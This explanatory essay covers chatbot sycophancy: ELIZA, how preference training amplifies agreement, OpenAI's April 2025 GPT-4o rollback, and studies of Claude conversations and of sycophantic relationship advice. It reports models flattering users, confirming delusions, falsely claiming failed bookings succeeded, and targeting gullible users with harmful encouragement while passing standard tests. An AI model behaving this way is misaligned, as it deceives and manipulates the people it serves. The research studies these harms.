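# How conversational AI changes users' beliefs, emotions and decisions, and why the effects are hard to predict

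## How a chatbot can change what a user believes, feels and decides

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that replies to a person in ordinary language over many turns. People use chatbots for facts, help with work, advice and company, and a conversation can change their opinions, mood or plans. Sometimes the chatbot's makers intend the change, but often they do not, and sometimes they expect the opposite.

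Even the first chatbot could leave users feeling understood. *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program found the highest-ranked keyword in each typed sentence, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces by a fixed rule, so "I am X" came back as "How long have you been X?" When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reworked something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist who lets the patient lead, because a patient asked to talk about boats assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. He wrote that this assumption lets the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood", and that any insight the speaker credits to the program is the speaker's own contribution.

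Weizenbaum had not expected people to respond so strongly to his program. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), by David Berry of the Eliza Archaeology project, gathers his recollections of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Ten years after his first paper on the program, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

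Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to create some illusion of understanding, but the depth of users' feelings startled him. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine's output, and did not set out to invent a chatbot. The evidence for such strong reactions is thin, though. The Eliza Archaeology project has found several versions of the famous sample conversation, with signs of editing before publication, and has been unable to identify the secretary whose reaction Weizenbaum described. We cannot tell from a story like hers how many users reacted this way, or how strongly.

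### From the conversation so far to the next reply

A modern chatbot runs on a language model rather than a list of keywords. The model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, engineers adjust through training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how such a model becomes a chatbot. In the first phase, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum discussion, and learns to predict what comes next. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, likens the result to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. Developers then give the model a dialogue between a user and an assistant that ends where the assistant's turn begins, and use the model's continuation as the reply.

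To answer a new message, the model needs the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless, meaning that ordinarily nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the programmer sends it again. OpenAI documents the same arrangement. (A newer Anthropic option stores the messages on the company's side for a few minutes, so they don't have to be resent.) Anthropic's guide adds that programmers can write the earlier assistant turns themselves, and the model will continue from them. Whatever is already in the conversation therefore affects the next reply, whoever wrote it and whether or not it is true.

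Pre-training alone produces a rough assistant. The assistant's manner comes largely from a second phase, post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores each reply, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A company may combine many reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much weight it gives each one shapes the model's behaviour.

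People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so developers show raters pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics. If the preference model gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that raters prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of half a point gives about 62 percent. In the idealised case, post-training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

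The multiplication can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that before post-training a model agrees with a false claim in 30 percent of its replies, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 62 times in 100. The share of agreeing replies rises to 41 percent with β at 1, 54 percent at 2 and 76 percent at 4, although the raters' preference is the same in each case. If the model never agreed with the claim before post-training, the share stays at zero. When raters prefer a correction, the multiplication makes agreement rarer.

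Raters seem to somewhat prefer replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed raters' choices between replies and found that a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. But the preference model in that work also rewarded truthfulness, so agreement and truthfulness compete.

### Sycophancy and the two loops

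Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, counting only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for excessive agreement or flattery in general, and OpenAI has extended it to replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive actions.

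The word "beyond" is important in the definition of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a correct claim or sympathising with a real loss is not a fault. Anyone who measures sycophancy must therefore first decide what response the situation called for, which is easy with arithmetic but much harder with a family quarrel when the chatbot has heard only one side. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted on Simon Willison's blog. An automatic classifier made these judgements, and I suspect human judges would disagree more about those two subjects than about others.

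Users tend to like sycophantic replies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people rated such replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbots that gave them again. This preference matters because of two feedback cycles, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

In the conversation loop, the user's message shapes the chatbot's reply, and the reply shapes the user's next message within the same chat. Suppose Maria writes that her sister has not answered a birthday message and probably never cared about her. The chatbot replies that her hurt makes sense and that a caring sister would have written back. In her next message, Maria drops the word "probably" and adds two old grievances. The model now has to continue a conversation in which both sides treat the sister's coldness as settled, and it suggests keeping some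 distance.

Maria feels better and presses the thumbs-up button. The company pools her rating with many thousands of others, and replies like the one she received earn higher scores. Some months later, the chatbot quickly agrees with what another user says about a brother, though that user has never rated anything. In this slower cycle, called the training loop, users' ratings and habits shape the next version of the model, which then affects users.

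Nobody in the example wants to damage a family, and the feedback loops don't have to lead to that. If the chatbot had asked in its first reply whether the sister had seen the message, Maria might have called her, and a thumbs-up for that reply would have rewarded the chatbot for asking.

### Measuring an inner state

Researchers have to infer what a person believes, feels, values or intends from the person's answers, words or actions. To measure a belief, they commonly ask the person to rate it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after the conversation. The timing of the first rating can matter, because setting out one's evidence can itself expose gaps in it. In the original experiments on conspiracy theories, participants set out their evidence before giving their first rating, so *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a version in which they give the rating first.

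Researchers usually measure feelings with a questionnaire of several items and average the answers into one score. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and contact with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. A third questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, measured emotional dependence on the chatbot, which included distress at being without it and a sense of needing it. A fourth measured compulsive or excessive use.

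Decisions are harder to observe, so many experiments measure stated intentions instead. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but someone who says they are willing may never do either. All these measures also depend on people answering honestly and consistently, and a conversation might change how someone uses a rating scale without much change in what they believe, feel or intend.

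### Trials, percentage points and standard deviations

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than light users. This could be because chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people seek out chatbots, or because something else, such as losing a job, leads to both loneliness and heavy use.

A randomised trial separates the effect of a treatment from existing differences between people by assigning them to groups at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, employment and even traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. In a very large trial, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

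A randomised trial can show the effects only of what the researchers assigned at random. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voices, and to have one of three kinds of conversation, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Differences between those groups can count as effects. But participants chose how much longer to talk, so the link between long use and loneliness is still a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so if everyone's loneliness fell over the four weeks, the season or the holidays could be the reason. Experiments on belief often deal with this by having a control group chat about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs.

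The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on how it is reported. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared replies that raters had preferred with the ones they had rejected. In one large collection, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9 percent; the rest were ties. That is a difference of 10.6 percentage points, but it is also correct to say that the first outcome was 43 percent more common than the second. In another collection the gap was only 1.5 points, and across the data it was often widest where the user deserved agreement, which makes the raters' taste for flattery look weaker than the usual account suggests.

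Questionnaires have different ranges, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start averaged 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, here between 1.45 and 2.99. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, would be 0.15 points on this scale and would move a person from the middle of the group to above 58 percent of it.

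Scores do not always follow a bell curve. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Most people must have scored near the minimum, so their dependence could get much worse but could hardly improve.

### How predictions fail

A chatbot can affect users in ways its developers did not intend, as ELIZA did when its users developed feelings in response to it. The effect can also be the opposite of what developers intended. They use post-training to make models behave better, but Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often increases during this stage. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update, which was meant to improve the model, had made it flatter users.

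Training a chatbot to have one trait can change others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warm succeeded but also made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Marks and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They propose that a model learns to play many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding one habit would then also strengthen other traits typical of people who have that habit. In their most striking example, a model trained to write insecure computer code went on to express a wish to harm humans. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory explains.

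Other predictions hold only for a while, or only for some people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users, which a forecast from short sessions would have missed. An exploratory analysis in the same trial linked a stronger tendency to emotional attachment with greater loneliness at the end. Differences between people can also cancel out in an average. If a conversation raises belief by ten points in half the participants and lowers it by ten in the other half, the mean change is zero. Rare outcomes are even easier to miss. One example is the delusional spiral, in which a user grows more and more confident of a false and often outlandish belief over the course of chatbot conversations.

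An unpredicted result isn't necessarily harmful. It may be an unplanned benefit, or the chatbot may have no effect where one was predicted. If a trial with two groups of 300 people each finds no difference between them, it has ruled out a large average effect but not a small one, because the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.16 standard deviations either way, or somewhat less if the researchers adjust for starting scores.

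## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what user ratings reward

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later. The staff expected a fairly subtle improvement, but the new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it the following Monday.

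### From rollout to rollback

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

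OpenAI's staff watched usage figures and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. The model receives these instructions as input for every reply, so changing them requires no retraining. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

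The restored version had the same fault in a milder form. Employees called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. They also report that in March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

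### How several small changes diluted the main reward signal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately and then combine them. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to how recent the data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

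OpenAI wrote in its fuller account of 2 May that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). Two changes then each move ten percentage points of weight to the thumbs signal. The frank reply still leads by 0.1 points after the first change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after the second.

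A model that starts out giving the two replies equally often ends up giving the flattering one 17 percent of the time under the original weights and 69 percent of the time after both changes, according to the exponential formula for post-training with β = 4. With either change alone, the flattering reply still scores lower, so a test of which reply scores higher would not have revealed a problem.

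OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time to isolate their effects. It suspected that the memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH blamed the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked. That can't be the whole explanation, because GG came before the new signal and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs-up data as a routine part of its training, so users' preferences may have influenced earlier versions in some other way.

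### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022 and OpenAI had researchers working on related matters such as emotional reliance.

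The company also ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. But training had rewarded HH for the kind of reply that earns a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. The test could therefore show whether the training had worked, but not whether users' approval was a good thing to train for.

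In the remaining check, experienced staff talk to each new model at length before launch to see whether it behaves sensibly. OpenAI informally calls this a vibe check. Some of these testers said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

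A few experts felt uneasy about the update, but its test results were good and OpenAI launched it, a decision the company later called wrong. The launch was defensible on the numbers alone. However, nearly all the favourable numbers about the model's manner came from users' immediate reactions, so they amounted to one piece of evidence rather than several.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its first post had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though neither post explains how to measure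 that. OpenAI admitted it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with an added reward signal that penalised sycophancy. On a test with fixed messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. Some improvement was expected, because training had rewarded low scores on a similar measure. Better evidence comes from early trials with real users, in which OpenAI found sycophancy 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. In October the company updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that this update caused a 65 to 80 percent drop in the share of replies that fell short of its standards for users in distress.

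OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's messages described this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. HH had done well on a similar measure, whether users came back daily.

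### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Training on ratings can produce worse behavior than flattery. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers collected conversations, trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, not pairs of replies to compare.

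The researchers built four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rated encouragement highly. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the trained model told them that the booking had gone through. In the third, users were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions, and the model came to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

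These results are not very surprising, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies. In the more important experiment, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded them. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to that 2 percent and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could tell the users apart because each conversation included background about the person, which described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model also targeted susceptible users when the background did not mention gullibility.

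The exponential formula applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why so few susceptible users are enough to change the model's behavior. If their prompts look different from other users' prompts, sensible ratings from the other 98 percent do little to protect them. This also makes the problem hard to detect, because an average over all users barely changes. After training with 2 percent of users susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before.

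Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to a subtler tactic, talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

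No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to provide much evidence. They argue that the result matters if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely. Whether a company's training would pick out those users is a separate question, and OpenAI reported no sign that the April update had done so.

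### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot undermines a person's judgement. It distinguished three ways this can happen: the user's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, their value judgements stop reflecting what they care about, or their actions conflict with their values.

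Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgements by pressing them into ranking economic needs above conservation when they don't really see it that way. Or it might distort their actions if they know the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the chatbot that fails to express their view.

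The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued or what they did after the conversation, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such a distortion. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. Because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness, the potential for harm exists whether or not the doctor abuses that power.

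AI models screened and rated the conversations, without any researcher reading through them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic would count as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would count as severe. The software then grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries that did not identify individual users.

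Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Anthropic, whose staff carried out much of the work, puts the rate of severe potential at 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

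These figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating them as precise. Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a "severe" conversation "moderate" counts as a match. Small errors can also distort the rates for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 percent. The first filter had the opposite effect, lowering the rates by missing about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

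The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the figures contained considerable error. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of conversations on health or on society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use, was below 1 percent. Flagged conversations were also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, were attached to the chatbot, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

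Distorted beliefs most often involved sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented things outright. The most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt, as in the example of Maria and her sister. Most of these conversations escalated as users proposed a theory, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and users built on the confirmation. Conversations about values or actions were usually steadier. People kept coming back to ask whether a partner's conduct was acceptable or what to write next, and Claude told them.

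### From potential to actual harm

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the researchers looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. A sign of distorted beliefs could be, for example, a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Going by the frequencies in Anthropic's chart, these were about one in ten of the conversations flagged for beliefs and one in fifty of those flagged for actions. The researchers confirmed no cases of distorted value judgements.

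In some cases of distorted action, people sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their intuition. The messages often led to arguments, rejection or blocking. People who had adopted false beliefs rarely expressed regret, and most kept those beliefs.

The true rate of harm could be higher than these figures, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to the conversation and say so. It could also be lower, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may change their mind the next day, and an automatic classifier can't establish that a surprising claim about a user's colleague or husband is false. Experiments can test the effect of such replies more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair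 a quarrel.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because ordinary conversations are kept only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of the increase.

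The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The data cannot separate these explanations.

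### What the thumbs-up rewards

Among the same rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The researchers found a consistent pattern in every topic area, so the difference does not seem to arise merely because people rate some subjects, such as love, more kindly than others, such as broken code.

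Ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but stayed above average when a user had come to hold a false belief. Users can only mark down harm they have noticed, and people who believe something false have usually not noticed. Training on thumbs-up data might therefore teach a model to avoid messages that users regret and come back to complain about, while still rewarding it for confirming their delusions.

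The comparison has some weaknesses. People who rate their conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked most of it and disliked the part that the classifier flagged. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, which they might have liked even better.

Sharma and colleagues also offer a more charitable explanation for the high ratings, that people may have a robust desire to defer. Someone who asks "should I send this?" may simply want an answer, and may be right to want one. By the study's own definition, deferring to a chatbot does no harm unless it leaves the person with false beliefs, values that aren't their own or actions they would disown. On this explanation, people gave high ratings because they got what they asked for, and they would find a chatbot that kept handing the question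 back tiresome and a little condescending. The regretted messages show that deferring sometimes ends badly, but they are a small part of the flagged conversations. Asking people again some weeks later, when they know how things turned out, would help settle whether this explanation is right, but the researchers had no way to do that.

Companies usually train on a preference model rather than directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so the researchers tested one too. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best reply from increasingly large sets of candidates. If the model favoured harmful replies, it should have picked them more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly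 changed. The model neither favoured these replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them. The grader that classified the replies was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect.

All of this comes from one company, which analysed its own product and used its own models for the ratings. Outside researchers have seldom been able to check such work, because the public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data.

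### Later work on where the agreement comes from

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, as users always do when they give a thumbs-up. The person who wrote a message believes the mistakes in it, but an independent rater may not.

Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit the conjecture. On claims about morality or other people that a grader had judged invalid, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies from competing models. The advantage was 3.4 points among crowdworkers who rated replies as if they were the users. Annotators in a project that sampled people from five countries to study differences in values favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The collections differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean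 test, but users' own votes look like the riskiest source of ratings on the same topics where Claude's conversations raised the most concern.

Preference models pick up some of this bias. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and prepared 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They scored the replies with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

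That mixture may explain a result that at first seems to contradict the usual account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier step in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

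The pattern depends on the kind of sycophancy. In a test of open-ended advice, the share of replies that protected the user's self-image too much rose from 41–53 percent before fine-tuning to 75–84 percent after it. Training on preferences then changed that share by at most 4 points. In a different test, fine-tuning made models less likely to drop a correct answer when the user objected. Later stages sometimes increased sycophancy. One model agreed with users' stated opinions 82 percent of the time after training on preferences and 93.5 percent in its final version.

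Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example replies may be more to blame than users' tastes. This is persuasive for the models they tested, and it would help to explain why GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the new signal. It is less informative about HH, because the developers of the three open models trained on fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from ChatGPT's own users and changed the balance between its signals.

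Replacing human raters with software doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose what the software rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make such software favour agreement. They trained a small model with scoring rules that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing a value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing it down, while values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

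They found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, which lends some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. Long, neutral analytical text slightly lowered it, so the increase seems to come from the personal content rather than the length of the input.

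## Advice on personal conflicts from chatbots that agree too readily

Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side in personal matters, then ran three experiments on people who received such advice about a quarrel. As the researchers predicted, the advice made people surer of themselves and less willing to make up. Later studies compared sycophantic chatbots with other alternatives, and some of their results are more reassuring.

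### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers gathered three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a newspaper-style advice column. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 sentences in which people described doing or planning something harmful or irresponsible, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

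The researchers gave these messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned. One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human commenter replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o sided with the user and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

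On average, the models sided with the user in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions. For ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. Overall, the paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

That figure is probably a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a relative increase. The paper's chart shows each model's distance from the human rate, and 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in ordinary requests, more than twice the human rate, and treating the figure as a relative increase understates the gap.

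For the ordinary requests and the harmful actions, however, these rates include only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly did not, because human judges could not reliably agree on the vaguer ones. For a typical model, that kept 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also calculated clear endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, most models still endorsed actions more often than humans did, but two of the smaller ones, from Qwen and Mistral, did so less often on ordinary advice.

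### Imagined quarrels and real ones

The preprint had two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in Science in March 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of the three, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. Voters had ruled against the poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the voters, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

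The third experiment used real disputes. The researchers looked for people who remembered a dispute much like one of four examples, such as a partner being upset about a visit to an ex's art show. They chose disputes that were mild, to limit distress, and that people could reasonably see either way. Each of the 800 participants then discussed their own dispute with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

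The researchers gave one version hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other hidden instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The affirming version was fairly realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often as it did when given the same conversations.

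The table gives the estimated difference between people who received affirming replies and people who received disapproving ones. Trust is scored from 0 to 7, and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
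| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

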